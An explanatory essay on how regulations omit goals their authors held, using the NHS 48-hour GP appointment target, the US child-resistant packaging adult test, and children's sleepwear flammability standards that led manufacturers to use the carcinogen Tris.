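# How regulatory rules fail by omitting goals that their authors intended

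## What it means for a rule to leave out a goal

Regulators write rules to achieve results such as safer cars, fair grades or shorter waits. Because someone has to check compliance, they base each rule on something an inspector, a laboratory or a computer can measure, which is nearly always narrower than everything they care about. A person or company can therefore follow a rule exactly and still damage something the regulators wanted.

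An appointment target in England's National Health Service (NHS) is a small, everyday example. In the early 2000s the government told general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors) that patients should be able to see one within 48 hours. A slot booked in advance for Thursday cannot go to a patient who rings on Wednesday, so many practices took bookings only for the same day or the next. Ward's *The patient will see you now* describes how they told anyone who wanted a later date to ring back nearer the time. A week before the 2005 election, a voter, Diana Church, raised this with the prime minister, Tony Blair, on live television. He replied, "That is news to me," and called the restriction absurd, according to the Politics.co.uk report *Blair tackled on 48 hour target*. Later that year, a survey of 117,000 people published by the Healthcare Commission, which inspected the NHS, found that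 30 per cent could not book more than three days ahead, Politics.co.uk reported in *Patients ‘guaranteed’ advance GP bookings*.

The target did not fail on its own terms. 4NI's *Report criticises GP advance appointments* carried a government statement that patients now saw a GP more quickly, and that they also rightly expected to book ahead. By January 2007 the Department of Health put the share of patients seen within 48 hours at 87 per cent, though Digital Health's *MP’s website checks two-day GP target* (2007) also reported that a Conservative MP doubted the official figures.

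### The terms

The *stated objective* of a rule is the goal that the rule or its test measures and rewards. For the GPs, it was an appointment within 48 hours. An *omitted goal* is one that the authors held, or soon said they held, but that neither the rule nor its test measures or protects. In the GP case, it was booking ahead. The goal must be one the authors held because critics can list many things that a rule neglects, and many of those will reflect disagreement with the authors' priorities.

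The 48-hour wait was also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the full set of goals (here something like "seeing a doctor when you need one"). The target was a *performance standard* because it set a result and let the practices decide how to achieve it. Performance standards are attractive because the people who run a surgery know more about running it than a ministry does. But that freedom also lets them find an easy way to reach the result that the ministry didn't foresee. An *optimiser* is any firm, person or program that searches for the best score on a stated objective. Formal models of incomplete objectives show that, under some conditions, an omission does more harm when the optimiser searches harder.

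In rules for products, the *test procedure* is the set of prescribed steps, equipment and pass mark that determines whether a product complies. The *test population* is the people, dummies or cases on which the tester tries the product. In an *automated rule*, software computes the decision in each case.

### Four places where a goal can drop out

A statute itself can omit a goal. In 2005 the US Congress required fuel producers to add ethanol to gasoline. Lawmakers hoped to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and oil imports, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013), published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank. But the mandate was set in gallons, and growing and distilling corn uses energy and releases greenhouse gases, so a producer could comply fully while delivering much less of the climate benefit. Congress addressed this in 2007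 by requiring renewable fuel from new plants to emit at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas than gasoline over its life cycle, including emissions from changes in land use.

A test procedure can also omit a goal that the statute names. European Union law required labels to tell shoppers how much energy an appliance consumes in use. The European Commission prescribed testing vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container, although suction can fall as the container fills. The manufacturer Dyson sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the labelling regulation because the test used an empty container.

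The test population is a third place where a rule can leave out a goal, even if the test procedure is sound. Abdukadirov notes that the crash tests behind the US airbag rule used a dummy the size of an adult man. Tests with such a dummy don't measure an airbag's effect on a child.

The last place a goal can be left out is the formula or code that applies the rule. In every case, a points formula for ranking applicants ignores anything it has no variable for, with no clerk to notice and set aside an unusual one. People can apply a rule just as rigidly, as the GP receptionists did. Who can restore the goal also depends on where it was left out. A programmer can correct a weight in an afternoon, while an agency that finds the gap in its governing statute may have to wait for the legislature.

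### Omission and the things that resemble it

Several other failures look the same from outside, and they call for different repairs.

*Gaming* means deliberately following the letter of a rule while knowingly defeating one of its purposes. Volkswagen did this when it programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test, run their pollution controls fully during the test, and pollute far above the legal limit on the road. The evidence for gaming is evidence about the regulated party, such as internal messages, concealment, or a design that makes sense only as a way to pass the test. The surgeries, by contrast, told their patients openly what they were doing. Gaming and omission can occur together, since a dishonest party looks for gaps in the test.

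When enforcement is weak, the rule includes the goal, but regulators don't make people follow it. Investigators can usually identify this problem by checking whether the product or practice that caused the harm complied with the rule. If it broke the rule and stayed in use, enforcement failed. If it complied, the rule's requirements are at fault.

A trade-off that regulators knowingly accepted is harder to distinguish from an omitted goal. A doctor who prescribes a drug expects some side effects without intending them, and weighs them against the benefits. Regulators also accept some harms this way, but the phrase "unintended consequences" is used both for these harms and for ones nobody foresaw. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) argues that people use the phrase to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The rulemaking record can help show whether an agency considered a harm.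 US agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and answer the significant ones when they issue the final text. If a commenter raised the harm and the agency answered, the agency made a decision, perhaps a bad one, rather than overlooking the harm.

A rule may also leave out harms from a technology that nobody could have foreseen when regulators wrote the rule. Whether this excuses the omission depends mostly on dates. Regulators have a fair excuse if the product reached the market five years after the rule, but not if a warning was published two years before it.

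The best single piece of evidence for omission in the strict sense is a purpose clause, the opening passage that lists a statute's aims, when it names a goal that no operative provision protects. This evidence isn't conclusive, because purpose clauses are easy to write and tend to include almost every goal. Officials' reasons for an amendment are more specific, but they come later, when officials want to believe they had good intentions from the start. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this problem with a rider who is thrown from a horse and then says he was simply dismounting. Documents written before a problem emerged are therefore more trustworthy than later explanations.

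The GP target fits these tests less neatly than it first seems to. *PCT network lead calls on managers to take responsibility for access targets* (HSJ, 2005), from the trade magazine for NHS managers, quoted Edna Robinson, who spoke for the chief executives of local health trusts. She blamed managers for a "simplistic" reading of the target, which would make this poor implementation. Another item in that week's HSJ (2005) noted that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had lobbied for more than a year to relax the target. Ministers therefore knew that doctors disliked it, but this does not establish that anyone had warned them about bookings. The proposed repair points towards omission. *Targets for GPs to see patients within 48 hours may be scrapped* (Laurance, 2005) reported that the health secretary, John Reid, said the government would instead pay GPs for seeing patients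 on the day the patients asked for, which would have added the missing goal to the measure. Robinson may well be right about the managers, but their simplistic reading fully met the target as the government had written it.

### Why authors miss a goal they hold

Merton gave the standard account in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He listed several reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. Two are ignorance and error, including the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so badly that one does not consider the act's other effects. He added basic values, which can require an act regardless of its consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict.

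Abdukadirov, summarising Merton, names ignorance and error as the main causes of unintended consequences, but omits the cause that fits rule-writing best, immediacy of interest. This is a focus on one result that keeps a person from considering an act's other effects. The act may be a perfectly rational way to get that result, but its effects can harm other things the same person values. Unlike with ignorance, the missing fact was easy to find out. Any GP's receptionist could have explained how a 48-hour target would affect appointment bookings. More research cures ignorance, but it does little for a rule-writer who isn't considering those other effects.

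Merton was describing an individual actor, but a ministry consists of many people with separate jobs. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener say more about institutions in *Risk vs. Risk*, the 1995 book they edited. They call the risk that a rule is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and a new or larger risk created by that effort a *countervailing risk*. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, explains that they classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The table applies their names for the four resulting types to examples from Abdukadirov, Esty and Wiener's later article, *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*.

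| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset.* US officials warn pregnant women off high-mercury fish; many eat less fish of every kind, and their children lose fatty acids that development needs. | *Risk transfer.* A well-organised community blocks an incinerator, which goes to a community with less influence. |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution.* Airport screening after 2001 puts some travellers off flying; they drive instead, and more of them die on the road. | *Risk transformation.* Removing asbestos protects the occupants of a building from cancer and exposes the removal crew to injury at work. |

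Esty finds the book's explanation of these mistakes convincing. The people who bear the new risk often have no say in the decision or live outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Graham and Wiener call this an "omitted voice". Recent and visible disasters also draw attention away from slow harms. And the legislature gives each agency a narrow remit, sometimes so narrow that the agency is not allowed to consider anything else.

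Countervailing risks and omitted goals overlap but are not the same. Some omitted goals, such as being able to book ahead, concern convenience more than risk, and a rule can also leave a goal as badly served as before without causing any new harm. Noticing a missing goal also doesn't remove the trade-off between it and other goals. Wiener draws a curve of the best combinations of protection against two risks that a society can reach with its present means. Along the curve, more protection against one risk means less against the other, and only better technology or a better-designed rule moves the whole curve outward. Someone who adds the omitted goal to a rule may therefore have to decide on a trade-off that was made by accident in the earlier version.

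Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that this way of thinking looks only for harmful side effects. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who counts surprise harms and skips surprise benefits will be biased against regulation. Abdukadirov replies that agencies already count side benefits, since these strengthen the case for the rule they want to issue. Both can be right, because Rascoff and Revesz are largely criticizing the reviewers and courts that check an agency's work, while Abdukadirov is describing the agency itself.

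### What a collection of cases cannot show

Omissions become known mostly because somebody complained and somebody else amended the rule. Known cases are therefore useful for studying how goals get lost, but not for estimating how often. Seven amended rules could mean that seven rules in ten thousand had the fault and regulators caught every one, or that seven hundred had it and regulators caught one in a hundred. Abdukadirov, who thinks the problem is common, conceded in 2013 that no study had measured how often regulators face trade-offs between risks. Wiener says he lists his examples to show how widespread the pattern is, not to vouch for each one, and that some of the claims are no doubt exaggerated. He qualifies the example of the asbestos crew by noting that the relevant figure is how much more dangerous the removal work is than whatever job they would otherwise have had.

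Lists of regulatory mistakes can shrink a great deal when checked. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 cases that critics had cited as regulation of harmless things. About a third involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In others, no government had regulated. Four remained as examples of harmless things being regulated, including the 1976 US swine flu campaign and saccharin. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed this classification, arguing that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm. Regulating a harmless thing is a different fault from leaving out a goal, so the four-in-88 figure can't be applied to omitted goals, but the length of a list still depends heavily on who checks it and by what criteria.

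The opposite error is also possible. An omission that hurts people with no political influence may never lead to a complaint that reaches the rule's authors, so nobody amends the rule or writes up the case. By contrast, patients who could not book a doctor's appointment were voters, and one of them questioned the prime minister on television a week before an election.

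## Child-resistant packaging that adults could not open

Congress wrote both of its goals for medicine bottles into the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, defines "special packaging" as packaging that children under five would find significantly hard to open but that is "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The words about adults were there for safety. *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the Consumer Product Safety Commission rule that eventually changed the test, says Congress worried that people who struggled with a cap would put it back badly or tip the pills into an ordinary jar.

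Congress also barred the regulator from prescribing particular designs, so the protection depended on the quality of the test used to evaluate manufacturers' designs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that test in 1971, and the new Consumer Product Safety Commission took responsibility for it in 1973.

### What the old test measured

The child test used 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. A tester gave the package to two children at a time and asked them to open it. If either child had not opened it after five minutes, the tester showed the pair how it opened, told them they could use their teeth if they hadn't already, and gave them another five minutes. The package passed if at least 85 per cent of the children could not open it in the first five minutes and at least 80 per cent still could not after ten. This was fairly strict, since nearly half of poisoning incidents involve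 two-year-olds, who are less capable than the children tested.

The adult test was much easier to pass. A hundred adults aged 18 to 45, 70 of them women, each had five minutes to open the package and, if it had a cap, close it again. The package passed if at least 90 of them succeeded.

But a person who can open a bottle within five minutes may still find it difficult, and hardly anyone at home would spend that long trying. The panel also included nobody over 45. The Commission later said the test covered only "the most able half of the population".

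The FDA's choice of panel is odd given the Act's history. The House of Representatives wanted to require special caps on only one size of each product, for homes with young children, so the expected users were parents, roughly 18 to 45 years old. The Senate argued that children also find poisons in other people's homes, and wanted the caps on nearly everything. Congress adopted the Senate's version, but the FDA chose a panel that matched the users expected under the House's version.

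The FDA did consider adults, but its test measured something less demanding than Congress had asked for. The agency also knew that the test was a first attempt, and its 1971 notice allowed for changes if experience showed a need. Edward Press, who led the joint committee of industry and FDA staff behind the test, expected revisions "within a year or two", but the adult panel stayed the same for 24 years.

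### What people did with difficult caps

The Commission drew on a survey of about 3,000 consumers, in which 313 people had left a child-resistant cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container and 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. In these groups, 42, 43 and 59 per cent respectively gave difficulty as their reason. Difficulty was a large part of the problem, but around half of these people gave some other reason, and an easier cap might not have changed what they did.

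In separate tests, 800 people aged 18 to 45 tried typical packages that had passed the adult test, and between 22 and 64 per cent found them difficult, depending on the type. This is the most damaging evidence against the old test because it comes from the test's own age group. A healthy 30-year-old is surely a "normal adult", even if it is debatable whether a 72-year-old is. Older people did worse still, with up to 44 per cent of those aged 61 to 75 unable to open packages that had passed.

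Other researchers studied cases in which children had swallowed medicine and asked what state the container had been in. In one study, 17 per cent of the medicines had been supplied in child-resistant packaging but were no longer in properly closed child-resistant packaging when the child reached them. In another, covering about 2,000 cases, 18 per cent of the reclosable containers had a loose or missing cap. Neither figure has a comparison group of homes where no child swallowed anything, so it's hard to say how much the open bottles raised the risk. The Commission said it could not estimate how many poisonings the new rule would prevent.

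A further 40 per cent of the medicines in the first of these studies had not been sold in child-resistant packaging. This was often legal, because Congress let manufacturers sell one size of a non-prescription product in an ordinary package, labelled for households without young children, and let pharmacists use ordinary caps when a customer or doctor asked. Congress meant these exemptions for elderly or disabled people who could not manage the special caps. But the harder the caps were to open, the more people had reason to use the exemptions, including people whose grandchildren visited.

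### Why ease of use was part of child safety

A GP practice could meet the 48-hour target without letting patients book ahead, although being able to do so was valuable in its own right. With medicine bottles, the stated goal of protecting children depended on the omitted goal of making caps that adults could use, because a cap protects a child only if an adult has put it back on. Ann Brown, who chaired the Consumer Product Safety Commission, gave this as her reason for changing the test when the Commission announced its vote in January 1995 (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1995).

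A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The Commission estimated that an ordinary or misused package keeps out fewer than 9 per cent of children, compared with at least 80 per cent for a package that passes the child test. Let *r* be the share of children that a properly closed package keeps out, and *u* the share of packages that adults use properly. The overall share of children kept out is then roughly

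*u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × 0.09

Suppose, using invented rates of proper use, that a stiff cap keeps out 98 per cent of children when used properly, but adults use it properly only 70 per cent of the time. If an improperly used cap keeps out no children, the stiff cap keeps out about 69 per cent overall. An easier cap that keeps out 90 per cent of children when used properly, and that adults use properly 90 per cent of the time, keeps out 81 per cent. The easier cap protects more children even though it scores worse in the child test. A manufacturer who tries only to improve the child-test score can make children less safe with a cap that still passes the lenient adult test.

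### The revised test

The Consumer Product Safety Commission first announced in January 1983 that it was considering changes. In October 1990 it proposed replacing the younger adults with 100 people aged 60 to 75 and cutting the time from five minutes to one, after 30 seconds to get used to the package. The Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1994), a further request for comments, described a commenter's suggestion that people needed longer to learn an unfamiliar design. The Commission adopted the suggestion.

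Under the final rule, each person has five minutes to open the package, and then one minute to open it again and close it properly. At least 90 of the 100 must succeed in both trials. Anyone who fails the five-minute trial tries two ordinary packages, with a minute for each, and if they can't manage those, the tester leaves them out of the results. This stops a package from failing because of people who struggle with ordinary packages too.

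The new test still measures difficulty indirectly, using older people's success at opening a package as a proxy for how easy younger people would find it. The Commission considered asking people whether they found a package difficult, but its staff thought the answers would be less objective and more variable. The proxy is reasonable, since a cap that most 65-year-olds can open in a minute is unlikely to trouble many 30-year-olds.

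The proposed panel included people aged 71 to 75, but the final rule left them out. Manufacturers had complained that this group's results varied too much. The Commission's answer in 1994 was to recruit more of them, because their success rate was significantly lower than that of people in their sixties, and to weight the age groups equally. In January 1995 it voted 2–0 for the panel of 60- to 75-year-olds. A newly formed industry group, the Coalition for Responsible Packaging, then circulated new objections. The Commission held back the rule, took more comments, and in June chose a panel aged 50 to 70, with half its members under 60.

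It justified the change with tests from the 1980s. The table gives the share of each age group that succeeded with the two hardest-to-open packages.

| Age of panel | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| 51–70 | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| 61–75 | 76.3% | 76.0% |

Both packages pass with the youngest panel and clearly fail with either of the older ones. The Commission concluded that a panel aged 50 to 70 would remove the worst designs at less cost to industry. It conceded that some borderline packages might pass that would have failed with the older panel, but maintained that the older panel was lawful. The Commission had seen the results for people over 70, so leaving them out was a deliberate trade-off. The 1995 account contains no comparable explanation of why the FDA stopped at 45.

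The final rule appeared in July 1995 and took effect a year later, but the Commission gave companies another 18 months to comply, until 21 January 1998. That deadline came fifteen years after the first notice.

### Industry's objections

The main legal objection was that elderly people are not "normal adults", since Congress had provided ordinary packages for them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission replied that the ordinary packages were for elderly people who could not use child-resistant ones, and that the Senate's report had described normal adults as "the broad range of the adult population" without handicaps that hinder their use of the packaging. One manufacturer suggested keeping older people on the panel but first removing anyone who could not open the package being tested; the Commission pointed out that every package would then score 100 per cent.

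Manufacturers also raised the serious objection that caps which were easier for adults to open would be easier for children. They calculated that, with 3.2 billion child-resistant packages made each year, every percentage point of lost resistance could mean 32 million failures. But the newer reclosable designs that the Commission had tested kept out 97 to 100 per cent of children, and 95 to 99 per cent of people aged 60 to 75 could use them. Strength had been a poor way to tell adults from children, and better designs could improve both results. The manufacturers' calculation also did not account for packages that people had left uncapped, which protect far fewer children than packages with slightly weaker caps in place.

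In more than twenty years the market had barely supplied easier caps, despite another argument that it would do so if people wanted them. Customers who disliked a cap could leave it off or buy the ordinary package, and neither choice rewarded a company that made a better cap. A packaging manufacturer told the Commission that it would be "foolish" to invest millions in a good closure while the rules still allowed competing ones that took force or tools to open. The Commission's exemption for products that need metal containers or aerosol cans offers some support for this view. The Commission granted it because easier packages for those products were less developed, and one inventor testified that interest in his new aerosol package fell by half within two months.

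A commenter warned that parents who switched to child-resistant packages might become less careful about where they kept them. The Commission called this speculative and said it knew of no evidence that this had happened when the caps were introduced. But eleven years earlier, the economist W. Kip Viscusi had published an argument, backed by poisoning data, that parents had become less careful.

### Poisoning deaths and the lulling argument

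Viscusi's 1984 paper and his longer *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* compared poisoning rates before and after safety caps and found no downward shift for the products that had them. He attributed this partly to parents leaving the caps off. He also argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care with medicines generally, which increased poisonings from related products without caps.

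The idea is that parents' care with one medicine affects their care with others. A family that stops locking the medicine cabinet because the aspirin has a safety cap also leaves the other painkillers unlocked. *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a Wichita Liberty blog post, reproduces Viscusi's text, including his estimates. After allowing for higher sales, he found that 47 per cent of the rise in painkiller poisonings was an unexplained upward shift starting in 1972. He concluded from this that the rule had, on balance, caused about 3,500 additional poisonings of children under five each year.

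Parents would have to become much less careful with capped products to cancel the benefit of the caps. In the earlier example, 29 per cent of the children who tried to open the package with the stiff cap succeeded, compared with at least 91 per cent for an ordinary package. Children would have to get hold of the capped bottles more than three times as often to end up worse off. For products without caps, any loss of caution adds risk with no benefit to offset it. This makes Viscusi's claim about the other painkillers more plausible than the idea that caps made aspirin itself more dangerous.

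The unexplained shift doesn't show that lulling caused it, because any other change around 1972 that his model left out, such as more parents reporting incidents, could have produced the same result. The consumer survey also supports a simpler explanation for many of the open bottles, that people found the caps hard to use. That doesn't rule out lulling, since few people would tell an interviewer that a safety cap had made them careless. The cause affects which fix would work, because an easier cap helps people who struggle with it but doesn't make parents more careful about what children can reach.

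Figures on deaths are more favourable to the caps. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported that Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, credited the packaging with a 45 per cent fall in annual child deaths from prescription drugs and about 460 lives saved since 1974. The Commission's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* put the total at about 700 including aspirin. These estimates come from the agency that ran the programme, but its staff did allow for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of these medicines people took.

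Rodgers's results also conflict with Viscusi's less directly than it might seem. Rodgers counted deaths from prescription drugs, while Viscusi counted poisonings, most of them nonfatal, from aspirin and other painkillers. They could both be right about the products they studied.

Rodgers published his estimate in 1996, before manufacturers had to meet the new adult test, so he counted lives saved under the old test, with its difficult caps. If his estimate is roughly right, the FDA's omission made a useful rule less effective but did not make it harmful overall. His figures can't show how many more children the easier caps have saved since.

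### The test in force today

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* still contains the 1970 definition and the provision for ordinary packages (as of June 2026). Current guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission keeps the 85 and 80 per cent marks for children and requires 90 per cent of adults to open a package within five minutes and, if it has a cap, close a second package properly within one minute. According to CHPA (2025), the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, the adults are 50 to 70 years old, and testers now try the package on groups of 50 children, up to a maximum of 200, until the result is clear. The guidance still lists a younger-adult test, which the 1995 rule kept for metal and aerosol containers. The commissioners had said they would revisit that exemption.

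Even a child-resistant cap that is easy to use protects children only if someone closes it. Between February and September 2017, five US poison centres surveyed 4,496 callers about young children who had got into pills or other solid medicines unsupervised, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. For liquids, the epidemiologist Daniel Budnitz promoted a small plastic valve in the neck of the bottle that slows the flow, which limits how much a child can drink even when an adult has left the cap off, according to Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids*. In 2008 he persuaded drug makers and regulators to begin an initiative to add these valves, which cost pennies each.

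## Flammability tests and the chemicals used to pass them

The officials who wrote the US standard for children's sleepwear worked under the Flammable Fabrics Act, which lets the government set standards to protect against an unreasonable risk of fire. They had no second goal to meet, whereas Congress required the medicine-cap test to account for adults as well as children.

The Secretary of Commerce issued a flammability standard for children's sleepwear up to size 6X (about age six) in 1971, after young children had died or been badly burned when small flames set their nightgowns and pyjamas alight. The fabric must stop burning by itself after a small open flame touches it, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1996 amendment, *Standard for the Flammability of Children's Sleepwear*. *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards* (Blum and Ames, 1977) describes the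 test. A technician dries the fabric in an oven at 105°C for an hour, lets it cool, and holds a gas flame to its bottom edge for three seconds. The fabric passes if the charred part is no longer than seven inches, and it must pass again after 50 washes. The Commission took over the standard in 1973 and issued a nearly identical one for sizes 7 to 14 in 1974.

Both were performance standards. Manufacturers could use any fabric, design or treatment that passed.

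### Why manufacturers turned to chemicals

Untreated cotton burns quickly and keeps glowing after the flames die, so it can't pass a test that requires it to put itself out. Drying the fabric in an oven first makes the test even harder to pass, because it removes the moisture that cotton normally holds. Even wool, which is naturally fire-resistant, failed when completely dry. The Commission kept the drying step because some children live in very dry homes.

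A manufacturer could treat cotton with a flame retardant, a chemical that slows or stops burning, but this required chemicals equal to about 20 per cent of the fabric's weight and could reduce its tear strength by up to 30 per cent. Polyester was easier because it is already fairly flame resistant, but untreated polyester failed a provision on melting drips in the standard for the smaller sizes. To pass, manufacturers coated it with tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, or Tris, whose bromine is thought to interrupt the reactions that keep a flame going. Blum and Ames cite evidence that the drips were not much of a burn hazard. If so, a minor clause in the test procedure led manufacturers to put a good deal of Tris into small children's pyjamas for little benefit.

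In 1971, 56 per cent of children's sleepwear was cotton and 27 per cent was a blend of cotton and polyester. By 1975 the blends had disappeared, cotton had fallen to 13 per cent, and synthetics made up the rest. About half of all children's sleepwear contained Tris.

The government wanted cloth that wouldn't burn, and Tris was the cheapest convenient way to make it, so manufacturers who used it weren't gaming the test. In Retro Report's documentary *Safety on Fire*, Frank Daniher, a former executive of Velsicol, the chemical company that made Tris, calls it "a very, very useful product." Some fabrics, such as modacrylic, resisted flame without an additive. But a modacrylic nightgown and a Tris-coated one both passed the test, so a manufacturer who looked only at the test and the price had no reason to avoid Tris.

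### How the harm came to light

Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested Tris on a strain of *Salmonella* that can't make histidine, a nutrient it needs. If a chemical damages the bacteria's DNA, some mutate back to making histidine and grow into colonies that researchers can count. About 90 per cent of the known carcinogens that Ames's laboratory had tried caused mutations in this test, and very few harmless chemicals did. Tris was more potent in the test than several known human carcinogens, although Blum and Ames cautioned that nobody had yet validated the test as a measure of how strong a carcinogen is.

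They calculated that a pair of pyjamas weighing 200 grams could easily carry six grams of Tris on the surface of the fibres, where skin could absorb it or a child could swallow it by sucking the fabric. Three washes would have removed much of this without spoiling the flame resistance. Manufacturers reportedly didn't wash the garments before sale because washing cost money and customers liked clothes to look new.

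Blum and Ames also tried to compare the risks. They estimated that the sleepwear standards might prevent 3,000 burns and 100 deaths a year among 50 million children, but warned that the figures were very approximate. They pointed out that a study of a few hundred animals could easily miss a chemical that gave cancer to just under 5 per cent of those exposed, and among millions of children that would mean tens of thousands of cases. They concluded that the cancer risk might be much higher than the risk of burns. Their argument is a good reason not to expose nearly every child in the country to an untested chemical, though it doesn't establish how many cancers Tris caused.

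When their article appeared in January 1977, the National Cancer Institute was already feeding Tris to rats and mice. The National Toxicology Program's *Bioassay of Tris (2,3-Dibromopropyl) Phosphate for Possible Carcinogenicity* (1978) summarises the study. Groups of 50 or 55 animals of each sex ate food containing Tris at one of two concentrations for 103 weeks. Rats of both sexes developed kidney tumours. Mice of both sexes developed lung and stomach tumours, and males also developed kidney tumours and females liver tumours.

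In April 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the sale of children's clothes containing Tris, after petitions from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Its *CPSC Bans TRIS-Treated Children's Garments* (1977) estimated that 18 million of these garments were on sale and up to 120 million were in people's homes. The Commission knew of no one who had got cancer from Tris. Parents had trouble avoiding Tris because manufacturers did not have to list it on the label or tell the government that they used it.

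The ban did not cover garments that parents had already washed, on the grounds that three washes removed much of the Tris and left no substantial risk. A year later, *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear* (Blum, Gold and colleagues, 1978) reported a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of ten children who were wearing or had worn treated sleepwear. Eight of them were wearing well-washed garments. Ten children are too few to estimate a cancer risk, but the result shows that washing had not stopped absorption.

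Pyjama makers left with unsaleable stock sued, and in June 1977 a court overturned the ban. The manufacturers still gave up Tris, according to Retro Report, but replaced it with a close relative, chlorinated Tris. Blum's group found that it also caused mutations, and manufacturers withdrew it voluntarily. Banning one chemical leaves the flammability test unchanged, so manufacturers turn to the next cheapest way of passing it. Suppliers at the time listed close to a hundred flame retardants.

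### What the regulators could have known

The bacterial and animal tests that implicated Tris itself came years after the 1971 standard, but there were earlier warnings about related chemicals. In 1971 Ames reported that ethylene dibromide, which has a similar structure, caused mutations in *Salmonella*. In 1973 the National Cancer Institute published a study in which dibromochloropropane, an impurity in the Tris used on textiles, gave rats and mice stomach cancer. Judging by the dates alone, the Secretary of Commerce has a fair excuse for not foreseeing the trouble with Tris, while the Commission has a weaker one for extending the standard to older children in 1974.

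But regulators could have asked what manufacturers would put in the cloth without knowing anything about Tris. In 1913, the chemist William Henry Perkin wrote that a flameproofing treatment should survive 50 or more washes and contain nothing poisonous or harmful to the skin. The 1971 standard tested whether the treatment survived 50 washes but not whether it was poisonous.

The division of responsibility made the dangers of flame retardants easy to miss. The Commission said that it could set performance standards but could not require manufacturers to test flame retardants for cancer before using them. It left safety to the chemical industry, much of which did not accept that responsibility. Blum and Ames concluded that no government agency had authority over the long-term safety of chemicals added to textiles. The Commission could therefore act against Tris only after someone else had shown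 that it was dangerous, and by then millions of children had worn it. The ban on Tris is fair evidence that the Commission wanted to protect children from toxic chemicals as well as fire, even though the test it had inherited measured only flammability.

### The 1996 exemption

The standards also did not account for what parents wanted their children to wear. Many wanted cotton, but untreated cotton pyjamas couldn't pass, so they put their children to bed in large cotton T-shirts or underwear, which the standards did not cover. The protection failed because parents avoided it, as people did when they left the caps off medicine bottles. A loose T-shirt burns more dangerously than close-fitting pyjamas made of the same cotton.

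In January 1993 the Commission stopped enforcing the standards against skin-tight garments sold as underwear, and asked for comments on a permanent change. It received more than 2,100 comments, over a third of them copies of a form letter, and nearly all favoured an exemption. Its 1996 amendment exempts all sleepwear sized for babies of nine months or younger, and tight-fitting sleepwear, which it defines by maximum measurements at seven points from chest to ankle. Exempt garments need only meet the weaker standard for ordinary clothes.

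Tight clothes are less likely to touch a flame. If they do catch fire, they burn slowly, because air reaches only one side of the cloth and the body absorbs some of the heat. Babies under about seven months can't move towards a flame, and the Commission set the limit at nine months because parents buy clothes a size or two too large. Blum and Ames had suggested both tighter designs and an exemption for young infants in 1977, as ways to prevent burns with fewer chemicals. The Commission justified both mainly by parents' demand for cotton and the danger of the T-shirts.

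The Commission estimated that between 1980 and 1993, hospital emergency rooms treated about 1,150 children under 15 a year for burns involving clothing. Sleepwear accounted for about 90 of these, daywear for about 860, and other or unspecified clothes for the rest. About four children a year died in clothing fires of all kinds.

Both sides used these figures. The Consumer Product Safety Commission voted 2–1 for the amendment. Ann Brown, who had pushed through the easier medicine caps the year before, dissented. In her published statement, she credited the low number of sleepwear burns mainly to the standards and saw no reason to weaken them. The majority agreed that the standards had helped, but thought tight cotton garments would add very little risk. Thomas Moore, who called it his toughest decision as a commissioner, said the deaths and injuries were now happening to children who slept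 in loose clothes such as T-shirts. The estimate for daywear can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate children who were in bed from children who were playing.

Brown accepted that tight cotton was safer than loose cotton, but objected that nobody knew which garments it would replace. If parents bought it instead of T-shirts, children would be safer, but if they bought it instead of flame-resistant pyjamas, children would be less safe. Parents might also buy a larger size for comfort, which would defeat the purpose of the tight fit. The Commission answered that from 1992 to 1994, while it was not enforcing the standards against tight underwear, sales of children's underwear rose from 476 million to 502 million garments and sales of flame-resistant sleepwear stayed at about 123.5 million. Those figures are encouraging, but the cotton garments had been sold as underwear, and cotton pyjamas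 on the same rack as polyester ones would compete with them more directly.

The two sides also disagreed about ten fires, taken from a 1978 review, in which babies had been wearing sleepwear. The majority set them aside because nine were whole-house fires and the tenth involved a home-made garment, so none was the kind of accident the standard was meant to prevent. Brown pointed out that in four of the ten the clothing had protected the baby from worse burns, and that at least two of those four garments were reportedly flame resistant. In five others the garment had caught fire and the baby was severely burned. The 1978 Commission had looked at these cases and refused to exempt infant sizes.

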